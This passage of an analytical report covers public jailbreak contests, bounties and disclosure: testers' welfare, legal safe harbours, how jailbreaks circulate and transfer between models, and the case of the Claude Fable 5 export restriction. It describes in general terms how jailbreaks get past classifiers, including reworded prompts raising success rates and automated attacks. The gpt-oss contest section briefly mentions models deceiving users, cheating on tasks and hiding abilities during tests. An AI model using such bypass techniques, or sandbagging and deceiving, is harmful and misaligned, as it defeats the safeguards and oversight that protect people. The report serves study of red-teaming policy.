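Willison's objection is strongest for harms that need only one answer, such as working code for an attack, while Anthropic's reply is more convincing for harms that require a long laboratory process. Even for those, "none" is a poor summary of a test in which several people got most of the way. Anthropic has since moved further from Willison's position by raising its rewards for universal jailbreaks and cutting them for narrower ones.

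A better way to report results would avoid choosing a single threshold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing a curve for each tester that shows the total number of harmful requests they have got the model to fulfil after each hour of work. A tester who gets three answers in the first hour and no more in the next 50 has found a narrow gap. A tester who gets nothing for 50 hours and then everything at once has found a universal jailbreak. A simple count would record each of them as just one success or one failure.

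The curves also help estimate uplift. If getting past the safeguards takes more time than the model's help would save, many attackers have little reason to bother. For this estimate, Clymer and colleagues have to assume that the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they represent, which is easier to defend for specialists than for anonymous volunteers.

### Duplicates and junk reports

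An open call for jailbreaks also attracts reports that are useless or that describe something the developer already knows. Developers seldom publish how many they discard. Anthropic's invited bounty received 113 reports, and its analysis excluded 28 as not applicable, which is a fifth to a quarter of the total, depending on whether the 28 were among the 113. Those participants had been selected, so an open programme would probably have to discard a larger share. Anybody can now have a model write a report, and curl ended its bounty after receiving too many unreliable ones.

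Junk reports take up reviewers' time and make the accepted reports less trustworthy. Suppose a programme receives 100 reports, five of them real, and its reviewers accept all five and 2% of the rest. They accept about seven reports, most of them real. If another 900 machine-written junk reports arrive and the reviewers are just as careful, they accept about 25, of which only five are real.

Duplicate reports can be more useful. If many people independently report the same technique, it is probably easy to find, and there may not be many others at that level of difficulty. The Good-Turing method in statistics estimates the chance that the next valid report will describe a new technique. This chance is roughly the share of reports so far whose technique nobody else has reported. If 60 out of 100 reports describe techniques that appear only once, the developer can expect many more new ones.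 If only five do, this crowd is running out of new techniques, though a different crowd might still find some.

The method works only if people find their techniques independently, but jailbreakers often copy from one another, which can inflate the number of duplicate reports. Prize rules can have the opposite effect. Someone who thinks a rival has already claimed the reward for a flaw has no reason to report it too, so the developer may never learn how many people found it.

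## What risks do the participants run?

Testing a safeguard can mean getting a model to write something violent, sexual or hateful and then reading it, which can distress hired testers as much as hobbyists. Outsiders who test without permission also risk losing their accounts or getting into legal trouble, and most people who enter contests earn nothing.

How distressing the work is depends on the target. Participants who test whether a model will write child abuse material may see a lot of upsetting content, while those trying to make a shopping assistant leak customer data will see little.

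### What employed testers report

There is little direct evidence on how the work affects people. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted that hardly anyone had studied its psychological effects, so researchers often draw on studies of content moderators, who review social media posts. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 188 moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress.

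Pendse and colleagues think red-teaming carries an extra risk because red-teamers help create the kind of material that moderators only look at. They compare it with a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a "learner", even though they knew the learner wasn't real. The signs were weaker when the learner communicated only by text, the version most like testing a chatbot.

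They also write that red-teamers report nightmares and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. But they collected no data of their own, and this claim rests largely on press accounts and one earlier study, *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024). *AURA* surveyed 67 people employed in moderation, data labelling or red-teaming, and interviewed 22. Only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming, and most of them did other content work too.

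The survey results were milder than Pendse and colleagues' summary suggests. On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours with harmful material slept worse, though the survey can't show that the material was the cause. Red-teamers typically worked with such material for about an hour and a half a day without a break, compared with three and a half hours for the whole sample.

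Averages can hide a few people who are badly affected, and the interviews suggest there were some. One tester had read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers used language. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful answers, the worse they could feel about themselves. Contests reward the same successes with points and prizes, which might ease that feeling or push people to do more of what causes it.

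### Testing for prejudice against yourself

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured these risks most directly, in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans stereotype as less able than people from the capital's prestigious universities. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express this prejudice. In total, the participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

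Participants answered questionnaires immediately before and after the task. In the table, the effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect size of 1 would mean that about 84% of people changed in the same direction as the average. The p-value is the chance of seeing an average change at least this large if there were no real effect.

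| Measure | Change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | – | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No clear change | – | 0.708 |

The fall in group esteem is the least certain of the four changes. With six measures, a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, and only the first three changes meet that threshold.

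Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heartbeat, and others felt ashamed or feared for their future. Several took the chatbot's answers as evidence of what other people privately thought, because it had learned from so much human writing. "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said. Another participant was ashamed of having tried to make the chatbot agree that people like him were inferior, even though every attempt failed.

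The study had no control group, so the researchers can't separate the effect of red-teaming from the effect of thinking about discrimination for 45 minutes. The participants may also have been unusually sensitive to the subject, since the researchers asked applicants about their bad experiences with this stereotype. But the researchers also screened all 117 applicants for signs of trauma and turned away seven, so an unscreened group might have reacted worse. Nobody reported lasting distress, but the researchers didn't follow up to see how long the effects lasted.

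Most participants nevertheless described the experience positively and were willing to do it again. Fourteen said 45 minutes was too short. Participants felt more capable with AI and more sceptical of its answers, and some were glad to talk about a kind of discrimination they rarely discuss. One said the answers had hurt but succeeding had made her proud. Kim and colleagues suggest that a sense of helping others like themselves may have protected participants' individual self-esteem, although they didn't test this.

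These results complicate the case for recruiting people who have experienced a stereotype. They may notice things that other testers miss, but they are also the most likely to be hurt by the answers. A red-teamer in Zhang and colleagues' study wanted diverse teams but worried about the long-term effect on members who repeatedly saw offensive claims about themselves.

### Which protections can an employer offer?

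An employer can limit how long people work with disturbing material, move them between subjects and pay for counselling. Pendse and colleagues add ideas from other professions. Actors have routines for separating themselves from a role after a performance, and a red-teamer who has spent the day impersonating an extremist could do something similar. Conflict photographers treat disturbing images like radiation, whose effects depend on the dose, and watch for signs that they have had too much.

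Offering counselling isn't enough, because some people don't use it. Everyone in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it, compared with 72% of the whole sample. Pendse and colleagues report that some moderators feared counsellors would tell their employer what they said. In one study of moderators, those who talked to colleagues had less distress, but those who used mental health services did not. This is a good reason to give testers time to talk to each other, but it doesn't show that counselling fails, since people in more distress are more likely to seek it.

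Software can take over some of the unpleasant work. One red-teamer found it reassuring to use a prepared list of prompts, because someone else had thought of them. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang and Suh (2025) give protecting testers as one argument for automation, but warn that relying on it too much can take away the freedom that makes skilled testers effective. Pendse and colleagues add that automation may leave people with only the strangest and most disturbing cases.

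An anonymous contest can copy a few of these protections. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON contest limited each person to 50 minutes, and Gray Swan's Discord community gives contestants people to talk to. But organisers who don't know the entrants can't screen them for trauma or notice when one has stopped sleeping. Time limits on the organisers' own website don't stop entrants from practising elsewhere, and although organisers can publish a helpline number, they have no continuing duty to the people who need it.

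Paid testers don't always have these protections either. Many red-teamers work on short contracts without health benefits, and testers hired through crowdsourcing platforms often work alone. A company that hires testers in these ways may give them little more support than a contest does.

### Accounts and the law

People in an organised contest have permission to attack the models they are given, but uninvited jailbreakers usually don't and may be breaking the terms they accepted when they opened their accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading developers' terms prohibited independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), companies' policies didn't let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

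Longpre and colleagues report that developers have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can disrupt a researcher's other work if it uses the same model. They say some researchers therefore chose less sensitive subjects, delayed reporting flaws or told only close contacts. They based these observations on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it isn't clear how common such caution was. They describe lawsuits only as something researchers feared.

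The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is one source of that fear. In 2022 the Department of Justice said it would no longer seek charges under the Act for good-faith security research, which it defines as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability". A chatbot that insults an ethnic group may not have a security flaw in that sense. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue.

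Participants may also risk breaking copyright law. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear whether a model's safeguards count as such locks, and some researchers and advocates want an explicit exemption for AI research.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in 2024. A developer offering a legal safe harbour would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would also protect their accounts from suspension. Protecting accounts is harder because a researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts. They suggested letting trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers' accounts, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Prior approval would do little for hobbyists with no institution to vouch for them,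 so an appeal matters more to the people who do most public jailbreaking.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) then made a broader case for letting outsiders evaluate models and report flaws. In their summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) ask developers for standard protections for researchers and shared infrastructure for handling their reports.

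HackerOne (2026) introduced a safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, including attempts to bypass safeguards. The company also promises to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised work, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively. HackerOne says a company shouldn't decide alone whether somebody acted in good faith.

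HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research has large gaps. Companies have to opt in to it, whereas HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default. The AI version doesn't cover products outside the programme's listed scope or research done for extortion. HackerOne's guide describes protection from legal action but doesn't mention account suspension, the penalty researchers have actually faced.

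Developers' own promises have conditions too. OpenAI's safe harbour on Bugcrowd covers only people who follow its rules. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and expects researchers to do only what is needed to prove it exists. Read literally, the definition excludes someone who jailbreaks Claude for fun and reports what they find, although Anthropic would have little reason to punish that person.

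Developers also invite selected researchers into access programmes, which removes most of the legal doubt for them. Longpre and colleagues complain that admission seemed to depend partly on knowing people at the developer. Researchers who depend on a developer for access also have a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

### What confidentiality costs testers

Testers who join a private bounty gain permission to test but usually give up the right to publish. Developers have a good reason to ask for this, because attackers could use a jailbreak that is published before it is fixed. Anthropic says in its disclosure policy that it supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and only wants to coordinate the timing to prevent harm to its services, customers and others.

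Anthropic's jailbreak bounty has stricter terms. Participants need permission to disclose a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it, so the need for time to make a fix can't alone justify the restriction. A blocked technique may still help somebody find a variation that works, which is a fair reason to withhold the exact method but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a class of safeguards failed.

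A tester bound by such an agreement can't warn customers or another developer whose model may have the same weakness. They also can't show the work to a prospective employer, or correct a developer that describes its results too favourably. Uninvited jailbreakers have none of these restrictions, which is one reason a capable person might prefer not to join a structured red team.

Secrecy can make distress worse if testers think they aren't allowed to talk about their work. Pendse and colleagues suggest that confidentiality agreements may not cover testers' emotional experiences, so testers from different companies could still support one another. But a tester can't easily describe a disturbing conversation without revealing some of its content. Developers could remove the doubt by stating in the agreement that testers may discuss their work with a therapist and other testers on the same project.

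### Is it enough that people volunteer?

Contests depend on a lot of unpaid effort. Kim and colleagues paid each participant $38 for a session of 2 to 2.5 hours, about $15 to $19 an hour, and promised the full amount to anyone who stopped early. Anthropic's public demo paid about as much on average, but nearly all its entrants got nothing.

The usual defence is that people choose to take part and often enjoy it. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that participants in an early Anthropic exercise felt positive about their tasks. This defence seems sufficient for someone who spends an evening tricking a chatbot into revealing a fake credit card number. Many people do puzzles for no pay, and few would say the puzzle's author is exploiting them.

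The argument that participants enjoy the work is less convincing when the material is disturbing or a company relies on the results. In Kim and colleagues' study, negative emotions rose while positive ones held steady, so people can enjoy the work and still be worse off. Those who find it upsetting are also likely to leave early, so interviews with regular contestants will make the work seem more pleasant than it is. And a company that uses volunteers' results to protect a commercial product benefits from their work whether or not they enjoyed it.

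Whether volunteering is enough also depends on what people knew when they agreed. *Locating Risk* (2025), based on interviews with 23 people who design tasks for crowdworkers, describes a lack of standard procedures or clear guidance for warning workers about risks to their well-being. For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues then discussed possible warnings with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three employees of crowdsourcing platforms. Workers wanted clear, specific warnings, but some designers worried that these would put people off. One designer expected most workers to switch on a filter that hid sensitive tasks, which might leave too few participants for a study.

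If that designer is right, many workers would refuse these tasks given an easy way to do so. A vague warning would then keep up the number of participants by leaving them uninformed. A product manager at one platform said that asking workers at sign-up whether they accept sensitive content gives the company "some cover" and that the support on offer could be more comprehensive.

Even a careful organiser can't predict everything a model will write. Kim and colleagues warned participants about offensive material when they applied and again before they began, and participants knew which prejudice they would be testing. Even so, the chatbots added prejudices that participants hadn't included in their prompts, 17 times across 81 responses. One participant had thought it would be impossible to get any harmful language.

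Participants can still give informed consent. Patients can consent to surgery without knowing how it will turn out, as long as they understand the main risks. A red-teamer similarly needs to know what kinds of material might appear and how bad it could get, and must be free to stop. Contest entrants can stop whenever they like, but someone who stops after spending 50 hours on an unsolved challenge gives up any chance of a prize. Kim and colleagues' participants lost nothing by stopping, though only one asked to finish early.

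Children need more protection because they are less able to judge these risks and may not recognise when to stop. The 11-year-old at the 2023 DEF CON event could at least choose mild challenges, such as getting a model to invent a landmark. Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, Mechanical Turk, lets task designers restrict adult content to workers aged 18 or over, but an anonymous website usually cannot verify a visitor's age. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study wanted schools to teach red-teaming so that children would learn not to trust AI blindly. A teacher could do this by having pupils prompt a model to make false claims about geography, leaving out violent and sexual material.

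## Do successful attacks spread beyond the test?

A working jailbreak can harm people besides the testers, but only if someone with harmful aims gets hold of it, either because it was shared or by finding it independently. The jailbreak also has to keep working, or work on another model, and the answers have to give that person real uplift. Researchers know much more about how jailbreaks circulate than about whether they help anyone do harm.

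### How jailbreaks circulate

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks shared publicly during ChatGPT's first year. Their 14 sources included Reddit, Discord and websites where people trade prompts. Of the 803 accounts that posted the jailbreaks, 79% shared only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Users of one site, JailbreakChat, voted for the jailbreaks that worked (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025), so visitors with no skill could start with the most popular ones.

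Five of these jailbreaks succeeded about 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. In November 2023 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT on which 71% of the collected jailbreaks succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when Shen and colleagues lightly reworded the most effective ones, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

Forums show only part of what people try. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched logs of real chatbot conversations instead. They counted 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics in about 17,000 harmful requests and grouped these uses into 5,700 clusters. That is about 18 uses per cluster, so people were either copying one another or repeatedly arriving at the same ideas, but the logs don't show which.

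Public jailbreaks now seem to stop working much sooner than they used to. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) analysed nearly 98,000 AI-related discussions on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025, with data up to July 2026 added later. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks for the main chatbots were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Nobody measured these lifespans, but users who want a jailbreak to work have little reason to exaggerate how quickly it fails.

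### Does an attack work on other models?

A jailbreak that one developer has blocked may still work on another developer's model. After the 2025 agent contest Gray Swan ran with AISI's support, the organisers tested attacks that had succeeded against one model on the others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks which had broken the most robust models transferred best, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A selection of 4,700 attacks also worked on two models that hadn't been in the contest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which is a good reason to rerun known jailbreaks on new models.

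Attacks from ordinary forum posts transfer less well. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 attacks that people had shared online between January and May 2025, tried them on nine commercial models and found only limited transfer. This is compatible with the contest result, because the contest's organisers replayed their best attacks repeatedly and tested agents rather than chatbots. A typical posted attack will probably fail on a different model, but an attacker can look for the few that work widely.

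The contest's organisers keep their selected attacks on a private leaderboard, partly to prevent misuse. This stops outsiders from downloading a ready-made collection, but nearly 2,000 contestants still know what worked. Those who broke the strongest models are the most able to cause trouble elsewhere.

### Do offenders use published jailbreaks?

Google can see what state-linked hackers ask its Gemini model when it recognises them. In January 2025 it reported that groups from more than 20 countries had misused Gemini but had not found novel techniques or vulnerabilities, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Computer Weekly reports that Google had seen only a "handful" of cases of attackers trying publicly known jailbreaks. One group copied public prompts into Gemini and got some routine code, but Gemini refused a follow-up request. Google (2026) said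 in February that it still hadn't seen such groups attack leading models directly.

These reports probably undercount jailbreaks, because Google can't report those it didn't notice and has a commercial interest in showing that Gemini resists attack. But if state-linked groups had relied heavily on copied jailbreaks, Google would probably have found more than a handful of attempts, since well-known prompts are easy to recognise.

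Criminals can also pay someone else to do the jailbreaking. Google found that underground services such as Xanthorox claimed to offer independent models but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. A seller needs one working jailbreak, and the customers don't need to find or understand any, so counting the people who share jailbreaks could greatly understate how many people can use one.

On the forums, however, Hughes and colleagues found much more interest in these services than success in using them. Users asked for free access, speculated about the future of crime and posted chats in which a model discussed illegal subjects in general terms. The apparent developers of one heavily publicised service shut it down and admitted that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had used any of these services to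 learn hacking or build working tools. Beginners mostly did better with the ready-made scripts that criminals had been sharing for years.

The study leaves out state hackers and serious organised crime, and a criminal with a profitable method has good reason not to post about it on the forums. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers on these forums depend on marketing, so if AI were giving beginners new abilities, somebody would be advertising it. That argument is reasonable for small-time crime but weak for professionals, who have less need to advertise.

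Reports about AI misuse in general are more alarming, but they are poor evidence that published jailbreaks are causing harm, because offenders can do a lot with AI without a jailbreak. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) said attackers had begun to deploy new AI-enabled malware in active operations. By May 2026, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a move towards using AI on an "industrial scale". From January 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw forum users adopt Claude widely, but mostly for ordinary business coding. If a user asks for a website without mentioning that it will be used for fraud, a model has no reason to refuse.

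Sexual images are a clearer case of harm. In 2023 a seller on one forum offered to make a fake nude picture of any woman for $1. Hughes and colleagues take such offers as a sign that people were selling access to jailbroken or poorly guarded models. A buyer needs no technical skill, and a single picture can hurt the person it shows.

### How useful are the answers?

Jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions, but more capable models may lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic applied each of 28 jailbreaks to questions from five science tests. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, including people in Anthropic's bounty program. The smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to think.

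The strongest attack tested was automated and lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. On a separate set of 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack got past Anthropic's classifiers at least 92% of the time on each of the three models that had them.

A jailbroken model that retains a high score doesn't necessarily give uplift, because the tests were multiple-choice, and choosing the right answer from a list is easier than guiding a beginner through a laboratory procedure. Jailbreaks also reduced performance more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%.

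This helps explain why a jailbroken model can be very capable while beginners on crime forums get little from it. Beginners often can't tell whether the code it writes is right, or fix it when it breaks. Someone with those skills can benefit more, but may have other ways to get the same help. The worst case is a skilled person who lacks one piece of knowledge that the safeguards would have withheld, and beginners' forum posts provide very little evidence about such people.

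### Three ways to handle a find

Someone who finds a jailbreak can keep quiet, publish it or report it privately. One way to compare them is to count offender-days, the number of offenders who have the jailbreak multiplied by the number of days it works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two offenders independently find the same jailbreak and that it works for 60 days if nobody reports it. Publishing it would give it to 200 offenders but get it fixed in two days. Reporting it privately would get it fixed in five.

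| What the finder does | Offenders who have it | Days until the fix | Offender-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Publishes at once | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Reports privately | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Publication is the worst choice here, even though it gets the fastest fix. With 200 offenders, it is better than silence only if the developer fixes the flaw in less than 120/200 of a day, or about 14 hours. To be better than the private report, publication would have to lead to a fix within 72 minutes.

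The result depends heavily on how many offenders would have found the flaw anyway. If 20 had found it instead of two, silence would result in 1,200 offender-days, publication would still result in 400 (assuming that the 200 include the 20), and a private report would result in 100. There seems to be no good estimate of how often offenders rediscover a jailbreak. Some tactics recur in Jiang and colleagues' logs, perhaps because many people think of them, but some of those users may have copied them from a forum.

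Offenders also differ in how dangerous they are. If the two who found the flaw themselves could each do ten times as much harm as someone who copied it, weighting them accordingly raises the harm from silence to 1,200. The harm from publication is only about 436, because most of the people it reaches are copiers. With a private report the harm would be 100, so that remains the best choice as long as the developer acts on it.

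Some developers will ignore a private report, and if they do so for 60 days, the report does no more good than not reporting the flaw. Even then, immediate publication would do more harm than waiting, because two offenders would take 200 days to reach the 400 offender-days that publication would cause. The finder could instead threaten to publish after a set period, such as 30 days. Carrying out the threat would result in 460 offender-days, with 60 during the wait and 400 after publication. But if the threat persuaded developers to fix the flaw within five days nine times out of ten, the average would be only 55. The threat would do less harm than an ignored private report as long as developers missed the deadline less than about a quarter of the time.

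Software companies usually fix a flaw before anyone announces it. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws in a public catalogue that had a traceable fix on the code-sharing site GitHub. The fix came before the catalogue entry in 97.1% of cases, with a median gap of 18 days. The sample excludes flaws without a traceable fix, so it probably overstates how often fixes come first. Attackers can sometimes work out a flaw by reading the code that fixes it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage because it can update a classifier for every user at once without showing anyone the change.

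A jailbreak may also work on a rival's model, however. If the finder publishes as soon as the first developer has fixed it, offenders can use it on the second model until that developer fixes it too. In the example, 200 offenders and a ten-day delay at the second company would add 2,000 offender-days, far more than the private report saved. A careful finder would tell every affected developer before publishing.

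### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models don't fit this comparison, because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't recall or patch existing copies, close their users' accounts, or make those users keep its classifiers. A jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy will keep working on that copy. If 200 offenders had it, they would accumulate 73,000 offender-days in a year, and reporting the jailbreak privately to the developer would not reduce that total.

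But a jailbreak may add little to what such people can already do, because they can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users had begun to share established jailbreaks for offline models, which don't update. These models were generally slower and less useful than the leading commercial ones and needed expensive hardware. These drawbacks will matter less as open-weight models improve.

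OpenAI ran a public contest on one of these models, gpt-oss-20b, which can run on most laptops with 16 GB of memory. It released the model on 5 August 2025, along with the larger gpt-oss-120b. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI offered $500,000 the same day to people who found new problems in gpt-oss-20b. The contest ran on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and drew more than 5,900 participants, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

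The disclosure terms were nearly the opposite of those in OpenAI's biology bounties, which require secrecy from testers. According to *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, a third-party summary of the rules, each team could submit up to five issues, had to explain in writing how it found them, and had to upload its findings as datasets on Kaggle. Team Unit420 (2025) put its work in the public domain, saying it did so to comply with the contest guidelines. The team reported finding 43 vulnerabilities and picked five to submit.

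Openness makes more sense for this contest than for a biology bounty. OpenAI couldn't fix the downloaded copies, so the people running them needed to know about the problems. The contest also focused mainly on behaviour such as deceiving users, cheating on a task or hiding abilities during a test. Publishing an example of a model cheating is much less dangerous than publishing a way to get help with a pathogen.

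The contest ended with a symposium where prize-winners and entrants with honourable mentions presented their work, according to Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. One of the attacks they presented also worked on o4-mini, which OpenAI had kept closed. Publishing a flaw in an open model, which nobody can patch, may therefore expose a flaw in a closed model that still needs to be patched.

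Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, praised OpenAI for seeking outside help but questioned what it had asked people to find. The contest sought novel vulnerabilities, while known problems such as child abuse material, misinformation and weaker performance in some languages got little attention. Weedon also wanted OpenAI to explain which findings it would act on and why, warning that outsiders otherwise can't distinguish real safety work from "accountability theater".

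Weedon published this two days after the launch, so she was judging the design, not the results. The published entries do let outsiders see what participants found, but they can't show whether OpenAI changed a later model because of them, which was the more important part of her complaint. She also pointed out that by releasing the models under a permissive licence, OpenAI had given up its power to enforce safeguards or revoke access. A contest held after the release couldn't restore that power.

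### The case for openness

People who publish jailbreaks often say that developers act only under public pressure, and there is some support for this. Shen and colleagues reported their findings privately to five organisations, including OpenAI, but only the research group LMSYS had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper. About a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues surveyed had no channel for such reports.

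Publicity doesn't guarantee a quick fix. One of the most effective jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection was public for over 240 days. OpenAI's November 2023 update did weaken most of the jailbreaks, but outsiders can't tell whether the company was responding to embarrassment or had collected the posts as examples of what to block. In the second case, private reports could have worked just as well.

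Another argument is that public examples help everyone build better defences. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training a small model on data generated from the tactics in their chat logs. Jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' public collection succeeded 14% of the time after this training, compared with 27% after training on older public safety data. The success rate of new attacks of the kind the researchers had generated fell from 68% to under 2%, and the model still answered nearly all the harmless requests that looked like attacks.

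These are large gains, although the biggest came on attacks very similar to the training examples. They matter most to small developers, who can't afford a bounty and may depend on public data. But the benefit came from a great many varied examples, and didn't require anyone to announce a working attack on a particular product before its developer had fixed it.

Openness is hardest to replace when outsiders want to check the results. Durner later corrected his own entry in the gpt-oss contest because a wrongly specified baseline had reversed the direction of one result. He published the exact prompts and code with the correction so that others could repeat the test. Outsiders can read the scores on Gray Swan's private leaderboard but can't repeat the attacks, so they have to trust the organisers that the attacks are varied and the grading is right.

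### The case for restraint

The argument for restraint is strongest when a jailbreak works on several models, produces answers that a skilled person could use, and would take developers more than a few hours to block. Such jailbreaks are more worrying than they were in 2023 because, according to Zhu and colleagues' results, a jailbroken model now loses much less of its ability. Evidence from crime forums counts against restraint for everyday cybercrime, where most jailbreaks soon stop working and beginners gain little from them. That evidence doesn't carry over to biological weapons, where a single capable user could matter more than thousands of forum members who gained little.

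A tester can say which model failed, on what kind of harm and for how long, while withholding the prompts until every affected developer has had time to respond. This would put some pressure on the developers and tell customers about the risk. Anyone who wanted to copy the attack would still have to do most of the work, unless the jailbreak is so easy to find that knowing it exists is enough.

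## What did the Claude Fable 5 case show about acting on a reported jailbreak?

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict an AI model, Claude Fable 5, through export controls. It had never done so before, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. Anthropic took the model offline worldwide for 18 days. When the government acted, nobody had publicly established how dangerous the flaw was, and people still disagreed about this when the model returned.

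Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners for defensive work. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

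### Testing before the launch

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. At launch, Anthropic also said that an outside bounty had produced none in more than 1,000 hours. As with Anthropic's earlier tests, these results couldn't rule out that someone would find one soon after release. Anthropic expected outsiders to find narrow jailbreaks, and probably a universal one eventually.

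AISI seems to have come closest to a universal jailbreak. CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. At launch, Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak. Its statement that no tester had found one may therefore be accurate, but it is more reassuring than the details are.

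The government apparently didn't treat these results as a reason to stop the launch. AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, a commentary on the affair, says Anthropic told officials about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

### A public claim and a private report

Within days, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had broken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also posted screenshots and what they said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

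Others took the claim at face value, including Schneier (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". But screenshots alone can't show whether the answers were correct or went beyond what a search engine or a weaker model provides. The system prompt is weak evidence either way, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

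Anthropic's reply has a weakness too. The company counted a bypass as a jailbreak only if the answers gave meaningful help, which confuses uplift with whether a safeguard failed. By 30 June it was using "jailbreak" more broadly, and described the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then as "minor", without saying whether it included Pliny's.

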